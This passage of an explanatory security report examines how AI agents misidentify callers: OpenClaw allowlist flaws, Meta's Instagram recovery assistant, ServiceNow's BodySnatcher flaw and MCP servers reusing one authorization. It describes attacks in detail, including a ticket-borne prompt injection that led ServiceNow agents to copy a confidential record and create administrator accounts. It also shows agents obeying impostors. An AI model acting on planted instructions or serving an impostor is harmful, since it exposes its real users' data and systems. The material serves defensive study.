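The mistake survived less visibly in some of the platform code. According to VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, this code looked up the names on the allowlist when OpenClaw started and replaced each one with the permanent ID of an account that had that name. Later checks correctly compared IDs, but if a stranger had already taken a listed name, the software could put the stranger's ID on the list, and every later check would accept the stranger.

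VPN Central reports that this affected Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that the security engineer Philip Garabandic found the flaws with an AI tool that searched for patterns from OpenClaw's earlier vulnerabilities.

The Discord flaw appears in the US government's vulnerability database as NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.7. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. The Slack flaw is CVE-2026-53823, and OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with a fix. The security company SecureLayer7 explains in *CVE-2026-53823* that any member of a Slack workspace who knew or guessed a listed name could gain all the access meant for that person, including the power to run tools and approve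 commands.

SecureLayer7 also credits the Slack patch with making permanent IDs the default. This is probably wrong, because the change that did so has a much lower number than those in OpenClaw's May release notes, which suggests it came earlier. If it did, an ID-only rule was already in force while the start-up code was still turning names into IDs.

These flaws were serious, but the records show no sign that anyone had used the Discord one in an attack when it became public. MITRE's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation of the flaw as "none" as of 17 June.

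The problem persisted on Matrix, an open chat network in which many organisations run their own servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* describes a flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.2.2. The code accepted display names, as well as the first part of a user's address without checking which server the user belonged to. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) again reported that a Matrix user could match an allowlist entry by changing a display name.

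### What a permanent ID leaves open

A permanent ID identifies an account, but someone other than the owner may be using it. *Agents of Chaos* describes a test in which a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message as social engineering. But they then checked their conclusion by asking on Discord, where Andy's account replied that he was still their creator. They treated this as proof, although an impostor in control of the account could have written the same reply.

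The agents also refused the alternatives that the researcher offered, such as photographs and questions only Andy could answer. Doug objected that the sender controlled these methods. The objection is sensible, but it would leave an owner who really had lost the account unable to regain the agent's trust. It would be better to decide in advance on some proof that does not depend on the chat platform, and to require it before the agent does anything destructive.

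An ID is also unreliable if the software doesn't check where the message containing it came from. The ten advisories in the February snapshot about unverified messages concerned webhooks, which are requests a platform sends to another program when something happens. Platforms can sign these requests so the recipient can check their origin. If OpenClaw skips the check, an attacker who can reach the receiving address may be able to send a message with any ID in it.

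The allowlist controls who can start the agent but doesn't limit whose words it reads. According to OpenClaw, the model's input by default includes quoted replies, earlier messages in a thread and forwarded material, even from people who are not on the list. Unless operators restrict this, an owner who asks for a summary of a discussion may expose the agent to a stranger's instruction, as the sales manager's assistant was exposed to the job application.

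### The reply that OpenClaw has one trusted operator

OpenClaw's maintainers objected to *Agents of Chaos*. The fullest account of their reply is in OpenClaw Report's *The Premise*, an anonymous article that strongly takes their side. In that account, core team members Peter Steinberger and Vignesh argued that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user and that the researchers had put it in a hostile group setting it was never meant for. They also complained that the study didn't compare OpenClaw with similar products, and that connecting the agents to Moltbook was known to be insecure.

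The official documentation supports the main objection. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority, so each installation should serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and people who don't trust one another need separate installations. This is a good answer to the cases where Doug and Mira worked for non-owners, because an operator who puts such an agent on a server with twenty people trying to break it has, under this design, let all twenty use its tools. The design is less reassuring for anyone who hasn't read the documentation and assumes that an agent with an "owner" will take orders only from that person.

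The argument is much weaker for the display-name takeover. A system with one trusted operator depends entirely on recognising that operator, and the documentation puts "identity first" in its order of defences, ahead of limits on what the agent can do. Ash mistook a stranger for Chris; the impostor did not ask it to serve two people with conflicting interests. A personal assistant with a single owner could make the same mistake if a stranger could send it a private message. An allowlist containing only Chris's numeric ID would have prevented the takeover, but one containing the name "Chris" might not have, given the flaws in OpenClaw's Discord code.

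The other two objections matter less here. Shapira and colleagues claim only that these failures can occur, not that OpenClaw is worse than rival products, so they don't need a comparison. Moltbook had no part in the private-channel attack.

The maintainers' actions also count against a broad reading of their reply. They issued advisories for name matching and fixed it platform by platform, while stating in the Slack advisory that the trusted-operator model had not changed. They evidently think OpenClaw must enforce the boundary between listed and unlisted people. By July 2026, OpenClaw's guidance listed group chats and use by several people as supported, provided those people trust one another.

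A May release by OpenClaw went further and let operators restrict dangerous tools according to who is asking. This identity-tiered authorization reduces the damage a less trusted member of a group can do, but it also makes correct identification more important, because a mistake can now promote a caller to a higher tier. GitLab's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) describes this error in earlier per-sender rules for group chats, where a sender could match a privileged person's entry through a changeable name. The fix made operators label each entry as an ID, phone number, username or display name, and treated older unlabeled entries as IDs.

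## Instagram account recovery: a support tool that sent reset links to strangers

OpenClaw's code compared each sender with a list, though often by the wrong detail. In the spring of 2026, Meta was running an Instagram recovery tool that skipped a simpler comparison and did not check whether the email address a user gave had ever been linked to the account. When users who could not log in asked an AI assistant for a password reset link, the system emailed it to whatever address they gave.

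Strangers used the tool to take over thousands of accounts. The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, linked the method to takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

### What Meta told the states

Meta explained the failure in letters to state attorneys general. *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter it sent to Nebraska on 5 June, calls the tool High Touch Support. When someone asked for a reset link, the system should have compared the address they supplied with the one on the account and rejected the request if they didn't match. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link anyway. The stranger could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second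 proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), prepared for users, gives the same dates as the start and end of the period in which strangers might have used the bug. The abuse may have begun earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that people on Telegram had discussed the vulnerability since March.

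An intruder could read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and in some cases get into the owner's linked Facebook or Threads account. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had looked at.

Meta counted people without 2FA whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably accessed. It called Nebraska's figure of 37 an upper bound, because some of those people may have reset their own passwords and logged in normally. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the national total. This is reasonable if Meta counted the same way everywhere.

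*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents that the *New York Times* saw. According to the documents, hackers breached 20,000 of these accounts and changed the usernames on more than 3,500. The two totals are compatible. For some of the other 14,000, strangers probably obtained a reset but could not get past 2FA, though Isaac and Tan do not break the figure down.

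### Whether anyone had to persuade the chatbot

Early reports mostly described a chatbot that hackers had fooled. The security journalist Krebs (2026) wrote of instructions for tricking Meta's assistant, and quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who considered bots as eager to help and as open to persuasion as human support staff. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, expected hackers to find many more tactics and thought Meta could not block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

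Meta rejected this explanation. It told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and its spokesperson Andy Stone told the *Times* that some back-end checks had failed but the AI agent was not the cause. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes a tricked chatbot and then, within a few paragraphs, gives Meta's account of the bug.

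The available evidence suggests that a check was missing. In the video that 404 Media describes, the hacker makes a short, polite request to link a new email address to the account, without inventing an emergency or claiming to work for Meta. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Ash, the OpenClaw agent, at first resisted its impostor, whereas Meta's assistant appears to have complied without persuasion. The number of accounts affected also fits a check that was missing for everyone better than a model that hackers had to persuade each time, but this is only suggestive because nobody has published the number of failed attempts.

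The hackers used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account's owner. This deceived Instagram's automated protections, but there is no sign that it affected the language model's judgement.

The assistant also asked for proof of a kind. In the videos it emailed a code to the new address, and the hacker read the code back. That established that the hacker could open the hacker's own mailbox. It would have been useful evidence if the address had already belonged to the account, which was the one thing the system failed to verify. (Meta's letter mentions a reset link and no code, so the videos and the letter may describe slightly different routes through the tool. Both depend on the same missing comparison.)

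Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, since it is selling AI agents to businesses, and no outside investigator has published the code or the logs. Its statement that the tool functioned as intended is not very reassuring, because Meta intended a chat assistant to start password resets for people who had not logged in, and relied on other software to stop the wrong ones. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift criticised this design in Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, saying that Meta had given the model privileged actions without the access controls that should go with them. His criticism is consistent with Meta's explanation, since the assistant was a confused deputy and could have been one even if its language model worked well.

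### A more suspicious model or a mandatory check

Training the model to be stricter about reset requests would have helped somewhat, but attackers can try again. If a better model turned away strangers 95% of the time and each chat were an independent attempt, someone who opened 20 chats about the same account would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The stricter model would presumably also turn away some honest users, who are less likely to try 20 times.

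A mandatory check, like the row limit on the salary database, applies no matter what anyone says to the model. If the software sends reset links only to an address already on the account, the link still goes to the owner. Schneier is probably right that nobody can list and block every way of persuading a chatbot, but Meta doesn't need such a list to keep reset links from going to strangers.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* makes this argument at length and concludes that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. The article proposes a few lines of code that refuse to change a recovery address unless the caller's authenticated session belongs to the account's owner. This rule is sound for logged-in users updating their email, but it can't work for recovery, because a person who has forgotten their password has no authenticated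 session. The code would refuse every honest user the tool was meant to help.

Stack Overflow also suggests watching for the same privileged action recurring across unrelated accounts. Meta could have counted reset links sent to addresses new to the account, and would have had about six weeks to notice a rise. Meta did have software that looked for takeovers. Meta (2026) described a system that had prevented one by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits close together. A hacker who used a VPN to appear near the victim would have avoided the first of those signs.

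### Recovering an account without the usual proof

Most of the access decisions described so far have an easy answer once the system looks at the right identifier. Account recovery often doesn't, because the honest caller has lost the password and perhaps the phone or mailbox as well. An impostor and a locked-out owner may both turn up with a username, a story and a new email address. The service has to fall back on weaker evidence:

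| Evidence | When an honest owner may lack it | How a stranger may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the email address on the account | They have lost the mailbox, or a hijacker has replaced the address | By breaking into the mailbox |
| A familiar device | They have lost or replaced their phone | By stealing or controlling the device |
| A familiar location | They are travelling or have moved | By using a VPN |
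| A selfie | The account belongs to a company or shows no face | By generating one with AI |
| A code sent to a new address | Hardly ever | By giving their own address |

According to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), Meta appeared to verify account ownership partly by location and sometimes asked for a selfie, a check that hackers got around with AI. Both kinds of evidence are especially weak for well-known people, whose home towns and faces are public.

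Meta promised to check the address a caller gives against the account's existing information. This works for people who have forgotten a password but can still read their email, but it doesn't help those who have lost access to their mailbox. It could even favour a thief who has already taken over an account and replaced the owner's address with their own. A system could also accept older addresses, and Meta hints at this in its letter when it describes the strangers' addresses as not "previously associated" with the accounts. But the owner may have abandoned an old mailbox years ago, and anyone who now controls it could use it to get into the account.

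Human staff used to handle some of the doubtful cases. Stack Overflow argues that a support worker would have been suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email, and that companies never wrote this judgement into their software because they assumed a person would always be there. The White House account, which had posted nothing since 2017, might well have made a person hesitate. But Goldin's comparison is a reason to be cautious about this argument, since hackers have long talked human staff into handing over accounts.

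Instagram also offered little human support. Krebs quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, and victims of the hack told 404 Media they had no way to reach a person. Meta claimed some progress on this problem, announcing in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. That could mean an improvement from 30% to 39%. The figure also doesn't show how many impostors succeeded, and a success rate based only on completed recoveries would count their thefts as successes.

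For owners who really have lost access to everything, a slow recovery would probably be better than one completed in minutes over chat. Meta could notify every address and device already on the account and wait several days before changing anything, giving the real owner a chance to object. This would annoy honest users and would not protect a dormant account that nobody watches, so some cases would still need a trained person with the authority to refuse.

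### What two-factor authentication stopped

Reports disagree about whether 2FA protected accounts from the attack. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attack bypassed 2FA entirely. Meta told Nebraska that strangers could log in only to accounts without 2FA. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that hackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but had not taken them over. Those resets may explain some of the confusion, because an owner who receives an unexpected reset message could easily conclude that 2FA has failed.

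The hackers who released the video supported Meta on this point, telling others on Telegram that the method did not work on accounts with any form of multi-factor authentication. They had little reason to understate what it could do.

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports at least one contrary claim: Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said she had lost a secondary account that had 2FA enabled. The hacker may have used another method. Meta's count of 20,225 can't show whether the attack defeated 2FA, because it includes only people without 2FA. If the attack did defeat 2FA on some accounts, the count omits them and is not an upper bound.

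2FA seems to have mostly worked for owners who had enabled it, because Instagram asked for the second factor at login, after the reset, and the assistant could not skip that step. The recovery tool itself had no mandatory check of this kind.

### The repair

Meta told Nebraska that on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled all the reset links that had come from it. It then made potentially affected users pass a security check and choose new passwords, and began a review of similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

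Some users doubted that the fix had worked. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites a TechCrunch report that more people lost access on 2 June, the day after Stone said that Meta had fixed the problem. Members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had removed only a "Get Support" button, so anyone who contacted the underlying service directly could still use the flaw. Meta contradicted them in its letter. It also forced password resets during its clean-up, which could explain some of the alarming messages, but not why people would lose control of their accounts. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether the fix worked.

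Internal documents described by Isaac and Tan show that Meta decided to pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all products on. The rest of the AI support service stayed available. This Week in Security described the shutdown more broadly, reporting that Meta had disabled the chatbot for the time being.

On 5 June Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool. By 12 June it had told users that it had fixed the bug and turned the tool off. It gave no date for the tool's return, and it is unclear whether Meta has relaunched it since. Meta also has not explained how a new version would recognise an owner who has lost access to the account's email address.

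## ServiceNow: impersonating a user with an email address

ServiceNow's software compared email addresses, a step that Meta's recovery tool skipped, but it treated a match as proof that the caller owned the account. ServiceNow sells cloud software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could act as almost any user of a customer's system. The outsider needed only the user's email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

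### Two checks that answered different questions

Many organisations let employees order a laptop or report a fault from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. A program called an integration passes their messages to Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. ServiceNow therefore has to identify both the integration and the employee whose message it is passing on.

The integration identifies itself with a secret that works like a password. ServiceNow added new integrations when it began letting outside AI agents send work to its own agents. These all used one secret, which never changed and was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where the integrations were active.

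ServiceNow used automatic account linking to identify the employee. According to its guidance, once the integration has passed its check, ServiceNow looks for a user profile with the same email address as the one in the request. The conversation then continues under that user's identity.

| Check | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | Does the caller know the password for this kind of connection? | Which program or organisation is calling |
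| Email match | Which account has this address? | Whether the caller owns the account |
| Second factor during linking (not required) | Does the caller have the owner's phone or authenticator app? | Whether someone has stolen it |

The design is reasonable if only an honest integration knows the secret. Slack signs the employee in, the integration passes on the right address, and ServiceNow relies on both. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, however, the integration is only quoting the employee, and ServiceNow treated it as speaking for everyone with an account. A different secret for each customer would have kept most strangers out, but a thief who stole one could still have named any user in that organisation. For this reason, AppOmni recommends asking for a second factor during linking, which would have stopped the impersonation.

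ServiceNow's documentation does not clearly separate finding an account from proving who is using it. *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* says that linking maps a chat user to a ServiceNow profile, but later says that automatic linking "authenticates your messaging users". Matching an email address can map a user to a profile, but it provides no evidence of who is typing.

Multi-factor authentication and company-wide single sign-on didn't help because they protect the login page, which these conversations bypassed. Unlike the Instagram intruders, an impostor on ServiceNow could give orders as the user without logging in.

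### How an agent made the impersonation dangerous

AppOmni judged the risk from the impersonation on its own to be "relatively minimal". The older chatbot follows fixed scripts written by a developer, and it sent its replies to an address the attacker didn't control. The worst outcome AppOmni describes is a message to IT support staff that appears to come from an administrator. This may slightly underestimate the risk, since the chatbot's scripts can include filing tickets and resetting passwords, and AppOmni doesn't discuss how an impostor might have used those.

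AI agents made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow had built a separate entry point for outside agents, which required the caller to have an account. The software then converted each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. Costello worked out that a message sent through the chat connection could start an agent in the same way, without an account. This worked for any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the agent wasn't available in any chat channel.

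One of the example agents supplied with ServiceNow's Now Assist AI Agents application could create records in any table. User accounts and their roles are also table records, so the agent could create an administrator. In his demonstration, Costello impersonated an existing administrator and had the agent create a new account with the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

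The agent asked for approval before making each change because ServiceNow had put the tool in supervised mode, which requires a person to confirm an action. But it asked the person in the conversation, who was Costello, the impostor. He could still send his approval even though the agent's replies went elsewhere and he couldn't see its questions.

ServiceNow mistook the attacker for the administrator. Because the agent ran with its user's permissions, the attacker could do everything the administrator could. Limiting the agent to permissions it shared with its user would not have stopped this attack, because both the administrator and the agent were allowed to create accounts.

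Costello also doubts that requiring single sign-on would have stopped the attack at the final login. An agent with administrator rights could have changed the login rules or opened another route into the system that needed no login.

### The fix, and two accounts of the flaw

According to AppOmni's timeline, the company reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers. ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) dates the public advisory to 12 January 2026.

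A week is a quick response to a flaw this serious, but neither change altered how ServiceNow matches users by email address. AppOmni calls the changes "point-in-time fixes" and warns that customers could recreate the problem with their own integrations and agents. AppOmni doesn't say whether the replacement secret is different for each customer, which matters more than the replacement itself. Customers who want a second factor must also check that their linking script carries out the challenge, because changing the setting isn't enough.

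ServiceNow wrote in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) that someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. This much shorter description does not mention email addresses, a shared secret or the example agent. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-12420* lists a base score of 9.8.

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but doesn't say how it ranked them. It sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents and promotes it in the same article, so it benefits from the argument that agents turned a minor flaw into a major one. ServiceNow's actions support that argument, though. The company removed the agent and classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that fits an over-powerful agent better than a failed identity check. The two explanations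 are compatible, since an administrator is entitled to create other administrators.

Some of AppOmni's statements about who was exposed need qualifying. Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that every ServiceNow customer was at risk because the agent came by default. But he explains in his own article that the agent came with the Now Assist AI Agents application, so customers who never installed it were presumably safe from the full attack. AppOmni also tells cloud customers that they don't need to do anything, whereas ServiceNow mentions in its record separate updates for hosted customers with unusual configurations and urges customers to install any they have missed.

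CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October fix. CISA also listed exploitation as "none" on 14 January. This is somewhat reassuring, but Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not reveal whether somebody has impersonated the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar internet address or a new account with an outside email address.

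An unidentified attacker did exploit a different ServiceNow flaw in 2026 to enter some customers' systems, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* (2026), which also reports that ServiceNow patched hosted systems on 5 June. The company disclosed little about what had happened (Fadilpašić, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, 2026).

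### Agents that recruit other agents

In November 2025, before BodySnatcher became public, AppOmni published another attack on ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow identified the user correctly throughout this attack, which involved no impersonation.

Costello set up two agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One sorted and summarised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket containing a prompt injection. When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, it followed the injected instructions and got the second agent to help. The second agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could see them.

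In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time.

A ServiceNow component called the Orchestrator looks for a suitable agent whenever a task needs one, so the first agent didn't have to gain the second agent's trust, as an OpenClaw agent under an outsider's influence might. The second agent ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the interaction, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. The first agent already had the administrator's permissions, so recruiting the second added only new tools to the attack.

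This follows from ServiceNow's default, in which an agent runs as a "dynamic user", meaning whoever invoked it. A customer can instead give an agent its own account, called an "AI user", with fixed roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that each component in a chain checks the identity of the one directly before it. If the first agent runs as an AI user with high privileges, the next agent checks those privileges instead of the requester's, so the requester's identity is lost, as in the salary example. Under either option, these checks don't depend on who wrote the ticket.

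ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello largely agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". He found this alarming because customers could easily overlook the settings responsible.

ServiceNow's position is partly right. If the ordinary user had started the same agents, the agents would have run with that user's permissions and couldn't have opened the confidential ticket. But a help desk receives text from everyone in an organisation, and the people who process tickets usually have more permissions than the people who file them. An agent that runs as its user can therefore use a help desk worker's permissions to carry out instructions planted in a ticket.

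### Which settings changed the result

Several settings determined whether the attack could work:

| Setting | Default when AppOmni tested it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both models on offer supported agent discovery | Agents on a model without this feature cannot find one another |
| Discoverability | On for every published agent | Turning it off hides a powerful agent from the others |
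| Teams | Agents in the same chatbot share a team | Separate teams stop a ticket-sorting agent from reaching one that changes records |
| Tool supervision | Set for each tool | A supervised tool needs the user's approval before it acts |
| Override of supervision | Off | Turning it on lets supervised tools act without approval |

AppOmni reports that the attacks succeeded only when the tools ran without supervision. In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the tool for creating records was supervised. The Hacker News described the attack as an abuse of default configurations, which is true of discovery and teams, but a customer who kept the tools supervised may have been less exposed than that coverage suggested. ServiceNow confirms in its reference documentation that the override is off by default.

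Supervision works better against planted text than against BodySnatcher, where the approver is an impostor and approval offers no protection. With planted text, the real administrator approves the action. An administrator who asked an agent to sort a ticket can notice that it is about to copy a different one and refuse, but one who approves dozens of actions a day might miss it.

Separating the teams doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. Planted text could still mislead the ticket-sorting agent, but the agent could use only the tools within its own team. AppOmni acknowledges that this limits the damage without removing the risk.

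ServiceNow also lets an agent's builder restrict which of the user's roles the agent takes on. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends this for agents that have highly privileged users but don't need all of those users' rights. If the record-changing agent could never take on the administrator role, it should be unable to create another administrator, whether the request came from planted text or an impostor. The restriction would do less to protect the confidential ticket, because an agent that handles tickets needs some role that can read them.

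The same documentation, updated in September 2026, describes a stricter default for who may start an agent. On newly activated systems, no one can start an agent that lacks an explicit access rule. Administrators of older systems must opt in to this default. It should protect customers from forgotten example agents that nobody has configured. But an agent that administrators are allowed to use would still start for anyone ServiceNow identifies as an administrator.

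## MCP servers that share one authorization among all callers

ServiceNow's software at least tried to identify the user who sent each message, but many MCP servers don't. Someone authorizes the server once, and the server then uses that authorization for every request, whoever sends it. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion. They analysed the code of MCP servers from public collections and reported that 2,846 of 6,137 (46.4%) handled authorization insecurely.

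Suppose an administrator sets up an MCP server for Slack on the company network and signs in. The server saves the access token, and the administrator's agent uses the server to read a private channel. Later, a contractor's agent sends the server the same request. The server uses the saved token, which is still valid, so Slack returns the messages. The contractor has not stolen a password or a token, and Slack's records show only an ordinary request from an authorized account.

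The attack works if a legitimate user has already authorized the server and the attacker can send it tool calls. The attacker doesn't need to control the server or obtain its credentials.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the server's position between a language model and an outside service. An ordinary web application tracks who has signed in and can check each request against that person's rights. A language model often runs at another company, may keep no state between requests, and can't be relied on to pass along a user's identity. Developers therefore have the user authorize the server directly, and save the resulting token so that the agent can keep working without asking again. The token then works for anyone who calls the server, much as the license Tymshare gave its compiler worked for anyone who ran it.

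### Three patterns of authorization

| Pattern | What the server does | What a second caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Runs every tool call it receives | Anything the tools can do |
| Cached check | Authorizes once, saves the result and applies it to all later calls | Anything the first user authorized |
| Check bound to the caller | Ties the authorization to one caller and requires a new one from anybody else | Nothing, until they get their own authorization |

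Code reviewers can easily miss the problem with the cached check, because the code contains a sign-in step and a test for a valid token. But that test only establishes that the server has authorization. It doesn't check the caller.

Huang and colleagues give examples of the first two patterns. One server, kjozsa_git-mcp, passes callers' arguments to the version-control program Git, which can launch other programs, so a caller can run commands on the host machine. Others let any caller operate a browser or the mouse and keyboard. None of these servers performs any checks. The Slack server redhat-ai-tools/slack-mcp and a server for querying Amazon cloud costs do authenticate, but only at start-up, with a powerful credential that they reuse for every call. Only these two let one caller benefit from another's authorization, since the danger of the Git server doesn't depend on anyone having signed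 in.

### How the analysis tool works

Android apps reach the camera or microphone through an operating system that checks their permissions at a known point. MCP servers have no such point, and each developer decides where to put the checks, if anywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore built MCPAuthChecker, which follows individual tool calls through a server's code:

1. It finds where a tool call begins to execute. A request contains only the tool's name, and developers connect names to functions in many different ways. MCPAuthChecker recognises seven of them, using CodeQL, a GitHub tool for searching the structure of source code.
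2. It traces the paths from that starting point to sensitive operations, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting an outside service. On each path it looks for an authorization check, and records when the check happens and whether it depends on the caller. A path that relies only on saved authorization counts as inadequately protected.
3. It tests uncertain cases live. If the code contains authorization logic but it is unclear whether the logic applies to every call, MCPAuthChecker runs the server on the researchers' own machine and sends it controlled requests. If a sensitive operation succeeds without an authorization prompt or an error, the existing authorization was enough.

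The live tests can't show that a stranger could gain access, because a personal server that its only user has authorized would also carry out the request, as it should. MCPAuthChecker sends its requests through a proxy that gives local and web servers the same interface, which simplifies testing but hides the main difference in who can contact them.

To measure the tool's accuracy, the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen projects by hand, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool found.

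| Task | Recall, Python | Recall, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Detecting authorization | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Detecting sensitive capabilities | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

These are good results for such varied code, though the Python figures for finding tools aren't quite consistent. Finding 94.1% of the 321 real tools would mean 302, but MCPAuthChecker identified 338, so about 36 of those, or 11%, should have been false positives. Huang and colleagues also don't report separate accuracy for the final verdict on a whole server, which depends on all three tasks.

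### What the 46.4% counts

The headline figure divides the 2,846 insecure servers by all 6,137 in the collection. But the detailed results list only 2,554 secure servers, so only 5,400 were classified. The percentages in the same table also imply that total. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the other 737 are missing. Perhaps MCPAuthChecker couldn't analyse them. Of the servers it classified, 52.7% were insecure.

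The smaller denominator undermines the paper's conclusion that developer tools are particularly concerning because 52% of them are insecure. The 52% is a share of classified servers only, so it isn't comparable with the 46.4%, and developer tools are about average among classified servers. The insecure share was 62% for analytics and monitoring servers and 47% for database servers. The reason to worry about developer tools is that they make up about two-thirds of the classified servers and often combine several powerful capabilities.

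The insecure servers fall into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Servers | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | No authorization check | 1,279 | 24% |
| AuthCache | One check, with the result saved and reused | 242 | 4% |
| AuthRuntime | Checks while running that rely on saved state in memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 | 30% |

The classes add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the number of insecure servers, so some servers fall into more than one class. This is probably because a single server can have several tools with different faults.

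Huang and colleagues describe caching as more common than having no check, yet AuthCache is by far the smallest class. AuthRuntime probably includes many more servers that share one authorization among callers, but it also includes servers whose checks are merely incomplete. The number that share one authorization could therefore be from 242 to about 1,880. Many of the other servers have no authorization to share.

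Popular servers were no more secure than less popular ones. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 (65%) were insecure, compared with 52% of those with 50 stars or fewer. The popular group is too small to show that insecurity rises with popularity, especially since half of the 58 servers with 500 to 1,000 stars were insecure. A few prolific authors account for many of the insecure servers, mostly because they publish so many servers. About a third of the servers by the three most prolific authors were insecure, which is below average.

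In a separate preliminary check of 87 MCP-related projects with over 1,000 stars, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Someone had already reported the problems in two of these projects, and the developers of a third had fixed theirs. The rate of about 9% is far below 65% because this check counted only one very serious consequence. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how many popular projects put their host machines in immediate danger.

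### Whether there is a second caller

Sharing an authorization among all callers does little harm if a server has only one caller. Huang and colleagues did not test deployed systems, so their results don't show how many of the flagged servers receive requests from more than one person.

An AI application can connect to an MCP server in two main ways. With stdio (standard input and output), the application starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges messages with it. With HTTP, the server waits for requests at a network address. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) explains that outsiders can't contact a stdio server over the network, and thinks most servers in use may be this kind. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds but don't say how many of each they flagged.

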